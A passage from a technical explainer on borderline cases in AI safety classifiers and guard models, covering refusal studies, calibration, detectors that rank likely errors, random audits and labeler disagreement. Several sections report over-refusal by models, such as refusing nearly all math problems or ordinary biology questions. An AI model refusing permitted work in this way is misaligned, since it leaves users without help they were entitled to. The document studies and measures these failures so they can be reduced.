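| 1% borderline, with 10% error; 0.1% error elsewhere | 1,000 | 990 | 50% |

Borderline errors become the minority if any one figure changes tenfold. The last row suggests that the same happens if all three change at once by slightly more than a factor of two, and few teams know these figures to within a factor of two.

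We also can't tell from the count of 4,000 how many of the errors better training could prevent. If η is 0.2 or 0.8 on every borderline request, the ideal classifier also makes 4,000 errors, so better training wouldn't lower the count. If labelers agree on every borderline request, a misplaced boundary causes all 4,000 errors.

### Evidence from language models

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, a study from June 2026, provides the most direct measurements. It tested three open models on the same harmful and harmless prompts in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 88% of the harmful prompts in languages common on the web, but only 44% in six rarer ones, including Swahili and Khmer.

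To fix this, the researchers trained a classifier on the models' internal representations of prompts in the common languages. They then used 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples to set its threshold for each rare language. When a prompt scored above the threshold, they pushed the model's internal state in the direction associated with harmful prompts, which makes refusal more likely. When it scored below, they removed that direction from the state. Refusals of harmful prompts in the rare languages rose to 67%, and refusals of harmless ones rose from about 10% to 13%.

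The researchers then measured how far each prompt's score lay from the threshold, ignoring which side it was on. The scale differs between models, so only figures in the same row are comparable:

| Model | Harmful, newly refused | Harmful, still answered | Harmless, newly refused | Harmless, still answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 1.12 |
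| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.70 |

The prompts that the system got wrong were closer to the threshold on average. The pattern is clearest in Gemma, where the harmful prompts that the model still answered were half as far from the threshold as the ones it newly refused.

Gemma is also the model where closeness to the threshold explains the most errors. The classifier had put 94% of Gemma's remaining missed violations on the wrong side of the threshold. But it had correctly flagged 68% of the harmful prompts that Qwen answered and 50% of those that Llama answered. For those flagged prompts, the classifier's boundary was in the right place, but the push toward refusal failed. The figures are averages, so they don't show how much the groups overlap, and the prompts in the rarer languages are machine translations.

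Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) study false refusals in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*. When developers train a model to refuse a harmful request, the model can also learn to associate refusal with the harmless parts of that request, which the researchers call refusal triggers. To find these triggers, they had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from training requests and keep everything else. For example, a request for a way to break into an office filing cabinet and steal documents became a question about how to open the cabinet legally and securely. They then had GPT-4o reword each trigger at three levels of decreasing similarity to the original.

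One model, an uncensored version of Llama 3, refused less than 4% of these harmless requests before safety training. After training that gave harmful examples 20% of the weight and ordinary harmless ones 80%, it refused 71% of the triggers, 71% of the closest rewordings, 64% of the next group and 45% of the loosest. With no harmless examples in training, it refused at least 96% at every level, so distance from the triggers hardly mattered.

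In a second test, Xue and colleagues compared a Llama 2 model's internal representations of triggers and of harmless questions from a public test set. For each question, they averaged its similarity to the 5 to 20 most similar triggers. Questions that the model refused were more similar to the triggers than questions it answered.

Similarity to a trigger and distance from the boundary are different measures, though they are probably related when training has put the triggers on the refusal side. The loosest rewordings were also vaguer and dropped details such as the filing cabinet, which may have reduced refusals regardless of distance. Still, the two studies used different methods, and both found that a model is more likely to refuse harmless requests that, to the model, resemble harmful ones.

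Requests that people consider borderline may not be close to the line where a particular model starts refusing. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) had four models predict whether they would refuse a request, then gave them the request in a fresh conversation. The test set contained 300 requests at five levels of harm, each in three wordings. Claude Sonnet 4 made wrong predictions on 9% of the requests that Gondil had called "borderline" and on 21% of those at the next level up, "likely harmful". The models almost never refused the "borderline" requests, so a prediction that they would answer was nearly always right. They refused 57% of the "likely harmful" ones, so their actual line ran through that group.

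### How many requests lie near the line

None of these studies measures how common borderline requests are in real traffic, and the usual benchmarks can't measure it either. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) describes XSTest and OKTest, two false-refusal test sets made up of safe prompts that look risky, and PHTest and OR-Bench, which generate such prompts in bulk. The benchmarks' makers chose the share of risky-looking prompts, so a 30% refusal rate on one of them could occur alongside almost any rate among ordinary users. Some of the prompts are also easy. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* finds that many prompts in OR-Bench's largest set lie among plainly harmless ones in the models' representations, and that models rarely refuse them.

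Gondil tested three wordings of each request, so a model would normally refuse 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% of them. This design leaves almost no way for a request to land in the zone where the model refused 40% to 60% of the time. Gondil's finding that at most one request per model fell in that zone therefore does little to support the conclusion that true ambiguity is rare. A better sign of ambiguity is how often a model treated the wordings of a request differently. By Gondil's count, this happened with 75 of the 300 requests for GPT-5.2 and with 32 to 38 for the two Claude models. Since Gondil wrote the test set to cover sensitive topics, these shares can't be used to estimate how often this happens in real traffic.

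OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports error rates on deliberately difficult test conversations and warns that they do not represent average traffic. OpenAI also took a random sample of past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this, had the new model write the last reply again, and graded the results automatically. From this it forecast that about 8.6 in every 100,000 replies would violate its harassment policy. A sample like this is the right starting point for estimating the share of borderline requests, but the forecast covers only missed violations and doesn't separate close calls from obvious ones.

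We have reasons to expect many cases to fall near the line. The best-known claim comes from a note Mark Zuckerberg published in November 2018. According to Packt Hub's summary at the time, Zuckerberg argued that wherever Facebook drew the line for allowed content, people engaged more with posts that came closer to it, even though they said they didn't like them. Facebook planned to counter this by showing such posts to fewer people.

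The note is now mainly of historical interest. It rested on the company's internal research, and no later public study appears to have tested its claim directly. The company, now called Meta, has also changed where it draws the line. *Mark Zuckerberg Announces Major Changes to Meta's Content Moderation Policies and Operations* (Hendrix, 2025) reports that Meta dropped some restrictions on topics such as immigration and gender. The note's claim was about attention per post, not the number of posts. If it was right, a wrong decision on a borderline post would affect more people than average, and writers who want attention would have a reason to write more of them.

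Chatbot users reword requests that the system refuses, even though they have no audience to reward provocative ones. In the model behind the strategic perceptron, the reworded requests land exactly at the threshold. Real users will overshoot or give up, so their requests are probably more spread out. A team can check this in its logs by comparing the scores of first attempts with those of requests that follow a refusal.

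### Errors far from the boundary

Some errors occur far from the line between acceptable and unacceptable behavior, and a team that checks only borderline cases will miss them. Unfamiliar inputs are one cause. In the study of rarer languages, Qwen refused 90% of harmful prompts in English but only 4% of the same prompts in Amharic. In most of the rare languages, the models' internal scores still separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, but the scores for harmful prompts had shifted downward. A threshold that worked for English was therefore too high for these languages, and clear violations fell below it along with borderline ones.

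Disguised requests also cause errors. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests on self-harm and violence in which usually no single message reveals the user's harmful intent, though the whole conversation can. A filter that reads one message at a time will give each a low score, and a labeler who sees only that message will agree, so both the representation margin and the label margin look wide. A better boundary between single messages wouldn't help, because the missing information is elsewhere in the conversation. OpenAI addresses this by also giving the model safety signals from earlier conversations.

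Spurious cues cause false refusals of the same kind. After Xue and colleagues trained the uncensored Llama 3 model with a standard set of harmless examples, it refused 96% of school math problems, up from none, and 99% of questions about database queries, up from under 1%. Math problems aren't borderline under any policy. The researchers think wording as general as "Can you help me" can become a trigger if it appears in enough harmful training requests.

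A classifier can also react to a topic as a whole. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI reported after the release of Claude Fable 5 that the model's safeguards refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions in the company's benchmarks. On another test, of long tasks for AI agents, the safeguards stopped the model on about 35% of tasks and flagged science questions as biology or cybersecurity. Anthropic had chosen to guard these topics heavily, so some of the refusals reflect a cautious policy more than a mistake, but the safeguards often refused ordinary requests that were far from dangerous.

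A model's own confidence also does not reliably separate the two kinds of error. In Gondil's experiment, 80% of GPT-5.2's wrong predictions about its own refusals had the highest confidence rating. The model gave that rating to 87% of all its predictions, so the rating was almost useless as a warning. A reviewer who checked only the less confident predictions would have found a fifth of the errors.

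A single failure of this sort can mean that borderline cases no longer account for most of the errors in the million requests. Suppose 1% of the requests are math problems and the system refuses 96% of them. That adds about 9,600 false refusals, more than twice all the other errors combined, and lowers the borderline share from 89% to 28%. Such failures are at least easy to notice, and one change may remove most of them. When Xue and colleagues used harmless training examples built from the triggers, refusals of math problems fell to 1%.

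## How to find borderline cases before they cause errors

Suppose a team handles a million requests a week and has time to read a few thousand. If it picks them at random, nearly all will be easy cases. A detector ranks cases by how borderline they seem, so that people can read the most likely errors first. It can use the classifier's own score, disagreement between classifiers, changes in the answer when the model is sampled repeatedly or the request is slightly reworded, or the model's prediction of whether it would refuse. The same rankings can help a team choose cases to label (uncertainty sampling) or hold live cases for review.

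### How to measure what a detector catches

Any detector can go through the same test, called error capture here:

1. Run the system on a labeled sample and mark its errors.
2. Rank the cases from most to least borderline, using the detector.
3. Take the top k percent, where k is the share of cases that reviewers have time to read.
4. Divide the number of errors in that group by the number in the whole sample.

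A random ranking captures k percent of the errors on average, so a useful detector has to capture clearly more than that.

*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) reports that ResponseGuard, a classifier that screens chatbot conversations and any images in them, misjudged 17.2% of test cases overall but only 5.5% of the half on which it was most confident. At those rates, 10,000 cases would include 1,720 errors, 1,445 of them in the less confident half. Reviewers who read that half would therefore see 84% of the errors, compared with about 50% if they read a random half.

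A team should run the test with k set to the percentage of traffic it can read, since few teams can read half their traffic and a good result at 50% doesn't guarantee one at 1%. It should also count false refusals and missed violations separately. A detector that captures 90 of 100 false refusals and 10 of 50 missed violations captures 67% of all errors but leaves 80% of the missed violations unread.

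### The classifier's own score

The detector that needs the least computation sorts cases by how far their score is from the threshold, using scores the system already computes. In many systems, the score is the probability of "unsafe" given by a guard model, a language model trained to label another model's prompts and replies as safe or unsafe.

These probabilities tend to be close to 0 or 1. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found that three well-known guard models made most of their predictions with 90% to 100% confidence. Newer ones are still overconfident. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) tested 13 guard models for expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. If a model is right 80% of the time when it is 95% confident, the gap is 15 points. Averaged over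 seven benchmarks, the error ranged from 9 points for the researchers' own model, LLaDA-Guard, to 26 for the worst. The largest version of Qwen3Guard, a guard model from Alibaba, had an error of 3 points on one benchmark and 27 on another, so an error measured on someone else's data is a poor estimate of the error on a team's own traffic.

To see how these scores form, Lek and colleagues showed guard models a prompt a tenth at a time. The scores often jumped from low to nearly certain as soon as an alarming phrase appeared, so a harmless prompt containing such a phrase can get the same extreme score as an obvious violation. LLaDA-Guard's scores rose more gradually. LLaDA-Guard hides parts of the text and compares how well it can reconstruct them under the labels "safe" and "unsafe". This takes six passes through the model by default, while an ordinary guard model needs one.

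A detector only has to rank cases correctly, so poor calibration alone doesn't make it worse. Na cut ResponseGuard's calibration error from 4.3 to 1.5 points by rescaling all its scores with a single number. When the threshold is one half, this kind of rescaling doesn't change the ranking, so the detector catches exactly the same errors.

Tied scores can't be used to rank cases by how borderline they are. Na also tested a guard model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and 99.8% of its scores were at 0 or 1. At that rate, only about 20 of 10,000 cases would have a score in between, and the scores would not help rank the other 9,980.

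### Disagreement between differently trained classifiers

If one classifier leans toward "unsafe" and another toward "safe", the cases on which they disagree probably lie near the boundary. Alibaba's Qwen team (2025), in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, used this idea to give its training data a third label, "controversial". The data consisted of more than 1.19 million prompts and responses. The procedure was as follows:

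1. Split the data into two halves, A and B.
2. Train two models on A, one strict and one loose, by changing the ratio of safe to unsafe examples.
3. Let both models label B. Where they agree, keep their label. Where they conflict, mark the case "controversial".
4. Train another strict and loose pair on B, and use it to label A in the same way.

The split prevents a model from labeling examples it saw in training. The team then split the data again and used a larger model to correct remaining labeling errors.

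The team contradicts itself on whether extra safe examples make a model stricter or more permissive. It first describes an experiment in which doubling the share of safe examples made a model more permissive, moving some borderline cases from unsafe to safe. It then writes that the strict models, which tend to predict "unsafe", had extra safe examples and the loose models had extra unsafe ones.

The first account fits the theory. Suppose an ideal classifier, trained on equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples, gives a request a probability p of being unsafe. The odds are p/(1 − p). Doubling the safe examples halves those odds, so the classifier now predicts "unsafe" only if p is above 2/3. Doubling the unsafe examples lowers the threshold to 1/3. The two classifiers then disagree where p is between 1/3 and 2/3. With fourfold ratios, they would disagree between 0.2 and 0.8, so the ratio determines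 how many cases count as controversial. The error in the text doesn't affect which cases get the label, because a case is controversial whenever the two models disagree, whichever one is stricter.

The finished guard model has two modes. Strict mode counts controversial cases as unsafe, and loose mode counts them as safe. The team measured both by F1, which combines the share of flagged cases that are truly unsafe (precision) with the share of unsafe cases that the model flags (recall). These are the scores of the largest version, with 8 billion parameters, on prompts:

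| Benchmark | F1 in strict mode | F1 in loose mode |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 |
| WildGuardTest | 88.9 | 85.6 |

Neither mode does better on every benchmark, probably because the benchmarks draw the line in different places. Many controversial prompts seem to be labeled safe in ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation, but unsafe in Aegis. Part of the difference could also come from the mix of cases, since flagging doubtful prompts lowers precision more on a benchmark with few unsafe ones. A team that tunes a filter on one of these benchmarks also adopts its policy on what counts as unsafe. The Qwen team reports an average F1 of 90.0 on seven prompt benchmarks, but it picked the better mode for each. Either mode alone averages about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of a competing model, PolyGuard.

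The procedure requires four training runs. To use it as a detector on live traffic, a team would need only one strict and one loose model, but would have to run both on every case.

Comparing two models fails when both make the same mistake. This is likely, because they start from the same base model and learn from the same data. If the labelers wrongly marked a whole topic as unsafe, both models will mark it unsafe too. Guard models from different companies probably share fewer mistakes, but they also disagree because their makers follow different policies.

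### Repeated sampling

A language model normally picks each word at random from its predicted probabilities, so it can refuse a request one time and answer it the next. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. This detector sends the same request several times and measures how often the decision changes.

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to four open models, 20 times each across four temperatures. Another language model labeled each response a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts received more than one label. Copyright requests were the least stable. For 89% of them, fewer than 16 of the 20 responses got the same label, while none of the 15 self-harm prompts was that unstable. Larsen suggests that the cause is the models' uncertainty about whether reproducing protected text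 is harmful at all.

The number of samples determines which cases the detector can find. If a model refuses a request with probability q and otherwise answers it, the chance that n samples all agree is

qⁿ + (1 − q)ⁿ

If the model refuses a request 90% of the time, five samples will all agree with probability 59%, and 20 samples with probability 12%. Five samples would therefore miss most requests of this kind, even though one user in ten gets an answer. Each additional sample requires generating and judging another full response.

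Some label changes come from the judge's errors. For Llama 3.1 8B, 32% of prompts changed labels under one judge and 27% under another. At temperature zero, where a model always picks the likeliest word, 81 prompts still changed labels with Qwen 2.5, and Larsen attributes at least nine of those changes to the judge alone. A person should therefore compare the conflicting responses before calling a request borderline.

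If a model reasons before it answers, each sampled answer needs its own chain of reasoning. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) sampled five chains of reasoning for each of 1,946 prompts and five answers from each chain, then scored each answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). Answers from the same chain varied much less than answers from different chains. In one model, GPT-OSS-20B, answers from the same chain had an average standard deviation of only 0.003. A team that reuses one chain to save money would see almost no variation, even for requests where another chain leads to the opposite decision.

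Guard models that reason are a poor fit for this detector because their verdicts rarely change between runs. When Na sampled five reasoning chains per text from one such model, two verdicts on the same text differed only 2.5% of the time. If five verdicts split, at least four of the ten pairs differ, so at most about 6% of the texts can have had a split. ResponseGuard, which scored about as well on replies, misjudged 15.3% of texts. If the reasoning model's error rate is similar, this detector would miss more than half of its errors, even if every split pointed to one. An earlier paper by Na, *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026), suggests that the verdicts rarely change because the reasoning mostly justifies a verdict the model has already reached. The guard model in that paper overturned its first verdict on only about 5% of inputs, and reasoning made it about 100 times as expensive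 to run.

### Small changes of wording

This detector rewords a request without changing its purpose and checks whether the decision changes. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, a December 2025 study, tried this on about 10,000 prompts. The researchers took 2,000 prompts from false-refusal test sets and had each reworded five times, for example in a more formal tone or with a milder keyword. They ran the prompts through nine models at temperature zero.

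The confusion index compares each refused prompt with the five most similar prompts that the same model answered. It is a weighted average of the differences between the paired prompts in their word representations, their predicted word probabilities, and how predictable each whole prompt is to the model. A model's confusion rate is the share of its refused prompts with an index of at least 0.75.

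Mistral 7B refused 499 prompts and Qwen 3 8B refused 500, or about 4.7% each. But Mistral's confusion rate was 40.88% (about 204 prompts), while Qwen's was 0.40% (two prompts). The researchers conclude that models with equal refusal rates can differ greatly in how consistently they treat similar requests.

The confusion index is an indirect measure, however. It rises when the model represents the refused and answered prompts more differently, so a high value may sometimes reflect a real difference between them. A team that needs a detector can use a simpler measure, the number of the six wordings that the model refuses.

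The study's check for equal meaning was also loose. It accepted any rewording whose sentence representation had a similarity of at least 0.60 to the original's, where identical sentences score 1. Many boundary pairs would pass that check, even though the decision should differ within each pair. When a rewording changes the decision, a person therefore has to confirm that it still asks for the same thing.

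Some changes avoid this problem because the right answer is known in advance. Lek and colleagues paired each of 250 safe replies first with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one. The guard models' task was to judge only the reply, so their verdicts should have stayed the same. With the unsafe prompt, the share of replies called unsafe rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 6 for LLaDA-Guard. The share changed by less than one point for two guard models that use separate instructions for prompts and replies.

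Rewording a problem won't expose an error if the cause remains in every version. For example, a model that refuses every math problem will refuse all six versions, so the count will look stable.

### Asking the model whether it would refuse

Gondil's study of April 2026, in which models predicted their own refusals, tests the fifth detector. It is cheap, since it takes one short question per request. Besides a yes or no, each model gave a confidence from 1 to 5. The table shows how often the predictions were right:

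| Model | All requests | Near the boundary | Predictions with top confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 78–79% | 98.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 75% | 96.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 66–69% | 89.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 56–67% | 76.3% |

Away from the boundary, the Claude models and GPT-5.2 predicted correctly at least 94% of the time. Llama predicted too many refusals, so it was right on 99% of the requests it consistently refused but only 69% of those it consistently answered.

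Accuracy drops near the boundary partly because of how the study defines it. Gondil counted a request as near the boundary if the model refused some of its three wordings and answered others, so a model that makes the same prediction for all three can be right at most two times out of three. The Claude models did fairly well by that standard, since their accuracy of 75% or more means they predicted some of the effects of wording. The only request with a refusal rate between 40% and 60% was a question to Sonnet 4.5 about the chemical ratios in common explosives.

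These figures are enough for an error-capture test, with the less confident predictions as the group to review:

| Model | Share of predictions to review | Share of wrong predictions captured |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 35% | 66% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21% | 6% |

For Sonnet 4.5, the detector catches more than four times as many errors as a random choice would, but for Llama it does much worse than a random choice.

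However, the test can miss wrong refusals because it only checks whether the model predicts its own behavior correctly. Suppose a model predicts with full confidence that it will refuse the question about the mayor's record, and then does. This counts as a success under Gondil's method, even though the model should have answered the user. Before relying on self-prediction, a team should repeat the test with labels that show what the policy requires.

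### Scoring prompts along a direction in the hidden states

A team with access to a model's internals can look for borderline requests without generating any answers. RASS (Representation-Aware Safety Sampling), the method behind *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs*, searches for harmless prompts that a model is likely to refuse. It works as follows:

1. Have a language model write harmful prompts, then rewrite each one into harmless prompts that sound similar. Filter out any that are still harmful.
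2. Run the harmless prompts through several models, and keep 120 per language that many of them refuse. These are the anchors.
3. Record the target model's hidden state (its internal representation) for each prompt, and compress it to a few dimensions.
4. Draw an arrow from the average harmful prompt to the average anchor, and scale it to length 1. Call it v.
5. Score every other candidate by how closely its own direction from the harmful prompts matches v.

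If h is the candidate's compressed hidden state and h₀ is that of the harmful reference, the score is

(h − h₀)·v / |h − h₀|

This is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, so it runs from −1 to 1. Suppose h₀ is at (0, 0) and the average anchor is at (3, 4), so v is (0.6, 0.8). A candidate at (4, 3) scores 0.96. A candidate at (6, 8) scores 1, although it is twice as far from the harmful prompts as the average anchor is. The score ignores distance, so a plainly harmless prompt can score as high as one at the boundary if it lies in the same direction.

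The researchers used the highest-scoring prompts to build MORBench, a test set of 8,400 prompts in seven languages and 12 categories. They compared refusal rates on its English part with those on the larger pool of candidates:

| Model | Refused in the pool | Refused in MORBench | Helped choose the anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 6.0% | 61.3% | Yes |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 5.7% | 32.8% | Yes |
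| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 5.2% | 8.8% | Yes |
| ChatGLM3 6B | 1.5% | 4.3% | No |
| Baichuan2 13B | 0.3% | 1.6% | No |

The large jumps for LLaMA 2 are weak evidence, since the researchers picked the anchors partly because these same models refused them. ChatGLM3 and Baichuan2 provide a fairer test. Their refusal rates rose about threefold and fivefold, so the method finds harder prompts, but ChatGLM3 still answered about 96% of them. Gains in other languages were smaller. LLaMA 2 13B's refusal rate rose from 7% to 12% in Japanese and stayed at 3% in Italian.

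Training on the selected prompts lowered a LLaMA 2 model's refusal rate on MORBench only slightly, from 32.6% to 31.8%, compared with 32.3% after training on random prompts from the pool. This form of RASS targets only false refusals, so a team would need different anchors to search for missed violations.

### Confident errors and random audits

The five detectors above look for signs that a model is unsure, such as a middling score or a changed answer. A confident error shows no such sign, so they rank it at the bottom with the easy cases. In a test by Lek and colleagues on harmless prompts with suspicious-looking words, WildGuard wrongly flagged one prompt with 99.4% confidence. Ranking by distance from the threshold would put that prompt near the end.

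Combining several of these detectors helps less than it seems to, because the same cause can make them all fail. If a harmful purpose becomes clear only over a whole conversation, sampling again or rewording a single message won't supply the missing context. A second classifier helps only if it has information or training that the first one lacks.

A random audit finds such errors because the team selects cases at random, regardless of the model's confidence, and has people label them, including those that look easy. The team also learns how many errors the detector missed, which it needs to know to run the error-capture test on live traffic.

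Suppose a team uses a detector to rank 100,000 requests, reads the top 1% and finds 200 errors. To estimate what share of all the errors this is, the team audits 1,000 of the remaining 99,000 requests at random. It finds five errors, which suggests about 495 among all 99,000. The detector has therefore caught about 200 of 695 errors, or 29%. This estimate is rough because the audit found only five errors, and the 95% range runs from about 15% to 55%. If the team audited 4,000 requests and found 20 errors, the range would narrow to between 21% and 40%.

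Audits are good at finding large groups of errors with a common cause. If 1% of requests are math problems and the system refuses 96% of them, an audit of 300 random requests has a 94% chance of including at least one of these refusals. Once a reviewer has seen one, the team can search for the rest.

Rare violations are much harder to find this way. At the rate OpenAI forecast for harassment, 8.6 violations per 100,000 replies, an audit of 1,000 replies has only an 8% chance of including one. A team can improve its odds by drawing extra random samples from groups where it expects more violations, such as rare languages or long conversations. To estimate the total correctly, it then has to weight each group by its share of traffic.

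## How to settle the labels of borderline cases

Sending all the borderline cases to more labelers helps if the labelers make random slips. Suppose everyone reads the policy the same way, but each labeler picks the wrong answer 10% of the time. A majority vote of three labelers is then wrong 2.8% of the time, and a majority vote of five is wrong 0.9% of the time.

Adding votes helps less when labelers disagree because they apply different thresholds. If 55% of labelers would call a request unacceptable (η = 0.55), a majority vote of three gives that label 57% of the time, and a majority vote of 1,001 gives it almost always. The larger panel gives a repeatable label and a precise estimate of η, but 45% of labelers still think the label is wrong, and counting votes can't show which side is right. A team should therefore find out why its labelers disagree before it pays for more labels.

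### The HateXplain study

HateXplain is a public set of 20,148 posts, each of which three crowdworkers labeled hateful, offensive or normal. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, found that the labelers disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. On 405 of the 950 disputed posts in the test set (42.6%), the labelers disagreed only over whether the post was hateful or offensive.

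The researchers then trained three classifiers from BERT-base, an older and fairly small language model. The first learned the majority label. The second learned the shares of the vote (soft labels), so a 2–1 split became 0.67 and 0.33. The third learned to imitate 106 individual labelers and averaged their predicted votes.

| Measure | Majority label | Vote shares | Individual labelers |
|---|---|---|---|
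| Accuracy on agreed posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy on disputed posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Accuracy on disputed posts labeled "offensive" | 45.4% | 46.2% | 24.5% |
| Average confidence in errors on hateful/offensive disputes | 0.710 | 0.648 | 0.495 |

Neither alternative closed the gap of about 22 points between agreed and disputed posts, and imitating individual labelers widened it to 28. The model that imitated them was less confident in its errors, but reviewers could use this only if it stays more confident when it is right. Its average confidence on errors can't show whether it does.

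Part of the gap may come from the scoring, because accuracy here means agreement with the majority label. Suppose two thirds of all labelers would call a post offensive and one third would call it hateful. When a panel of three splits 2–1 on such a post, the majority label is "offensive" only two thirds of the time. A classifier that always gave the answer most labelers would give would therefore score 67% on these split posts.

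In 57.4% of disputed posts, at least one labeler chose "normal", although Muhumuza and colleagues argue that disagreement concentrates where offense turns into hatred. For a website that removes both hateful and offensive posts, these disputes matter more than those between "offensive" and "hateful", because they concern whether to remove the post at all.

The labelers had also highlighted the words that justified their choice. People who read a post carelessly would probably highlight different words. But in disputes over whether a post was hateful or offensive, pairs who chose different labels overlapped in their highlighting about as much as pairs who agreed (0.59 and 0.57, where 1 means identical words). This suggests that many labelers saw the same evidence and judged it differently. Three labelers per post are too few to distinguish a stable difference in thresholds from one person's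 guess, and the study covers only one dataset and one type of model.

### The relabeling of WildGuardMix

In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) relabeled borderline prompts from WildGuardMix, a dataset for training safety classifiers. They trained three classifiers on a tenth of its English prompts, ran them on the rest, and selected those whose average predicted probability of harm was between 0.35 and 0.65. Six students then labeled the selected prompts without seeing the original labels. They wrote one sentence about what the user wanted for each prompt and rated its harm on a four-point scale. The final set has 1,275 prompts.

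After the researchers reduced the ratings to "safe" or "harmful", 27.5% of the labels differed from the originals, with the students changing 15.2% from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. These figures apply only to the borderline prompts. Not every change corrects a mistake, because the students also disagreed with each other. Their kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.55. If about half the labels were "harmful", two students would disagree on about 22.5% of prompts, which is not much less than the 27.5% that differed from the originals.

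The new labels were still more useful for training. With everything else the same, they raised a classifier's average F1 from 0.800 to 0.811. Adding the sentences about the user's aim raised it to 0.822.

### Four causes of disagreement

Labelers can agree because they all misread the policy in the same way, so agreement doesn't prove that a label is right. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, make this point after reviewing 132 publications and interviewing ten researchers who had worked on labeling projects. They sort labeling problems by source, and four of their sources matter most for borderline cases:

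| Cause | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Careless error | The same labeler gives a different answer on seeing the case again | Retrain labelers or collect more votes |
| Missing context | Labelers guess differently about who is asking, or why | Add the context or drop the case |
| Unclear rule | Labelers agree on the facts but read a phrase in the rule differently | Rewrite the rule |
| Disagreement about values | Labelers agree on the facts and the wording, repeat their answers, and still differ on what is acceptable | Choose a line openly and keep a record of the votes |

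Few teams check whether labelers repeat their own answers. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers, of which only 56 reported such a check. Researchers haven't agreed on how long to wait before the second round of labeling. Even careful labelers may change their minds about a case right at their own threshold, so the second round should include some easy cases. Someone who changes answers on those too is probably careless.

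Sentences like the ones the students wrote can help identify the other causes. If two labelers describe different aims for the same prompt, the prompt probably lacks context. If they describe the same aim but give different labels, the cause is more likely the rule or their values. The request for a single campaign leaflet lacks context because it doesn't say what the staff will do with the text, and OpenAI's rule depends on that.

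Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, infer each labeler's unwritten rules from the labels alone. Their annotator policy models work as follows:

1. A language model lists concepts that could matter for safety, such as "the user asks for advice" or "the chatbot changes the subject".
2. Software marks which concepts occur in each conversation.
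3. For each labeler, an algorithm finds short combinations of concepts that predict the label "unsafe".
4. The researchers compare these combinations with ones fitted to expert labels.

The study applied this approach to 350 chatbot conversations, each rated by the same 123 people. The raters were supposed to judge only the chatbot's replies, but some misunderstood the task and marked a conversation unsafe whenever the user said something harmful. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts had called such replies safe, but the policy didn't clearly cover them.

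Some differences between raters followed age or education. In one conversation, a user claimed that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot replied kindly and moved on to Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to call this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. Oesterling and colleagues treat this as a difference in values, but acknowledge that such differences are hard to separate from unclear rules, because clarifying a rule often means choosing whose view prevails.

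In tests on labels from five language models, the inferred rules predicted 71% to 83% of new labels correctly. They also revealed differences the researchers had planted, such as an instruction to treat weapons as safe. But the method needs many labels from each person, and with only 350 conversations some rules will fit by chance. So a team should treat an inferred rule as a reason to ask the labeler about it.

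### Rewriting the rule

Small changes in wording can remove much of the disagreement over an unclear rule. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) gave one language model 12 instructions for interpreting rules, adapted from legal practice, and had it use each one to judge whether chatbot replies followed the rules. They scored disagreement on each rule from 0, when all 12 verdicts matched, to 1, when they split evenly. If one verdict differs from the other 11, the score is 0.41.

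Disagreement over the rule that a reply must "minimize overall threats to humanity" averaged 0.413 across 5,000 real conversations. It fell to 0.033 for a revised version, which asks the reply to "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity". Disagreement over the four other rules also fell sharply, to between 0.016 and 0.096.

However, rewriting a rule can change what it requires. One rule required the chatbot to "discourage and oppose" torture and other cruelty, and its revision required it not to "promote or condone" them. (The paper's discussion gives these two versions in the opposite order from its list of rules.) A soup recipe clearly doesn't promote or condone cruelty, but it's hard to say whether it discourages and opposes it. The new wording may therefore have reduced disagreement mainly by making the rule easy to satisfy in conversations unrelated to cruelty.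 Most of the seven people who compared the selected versions saw no substantial change in meaning. He and colleagues still warn that greater consistency doesn't guarantee that a rule matches its author's intent.

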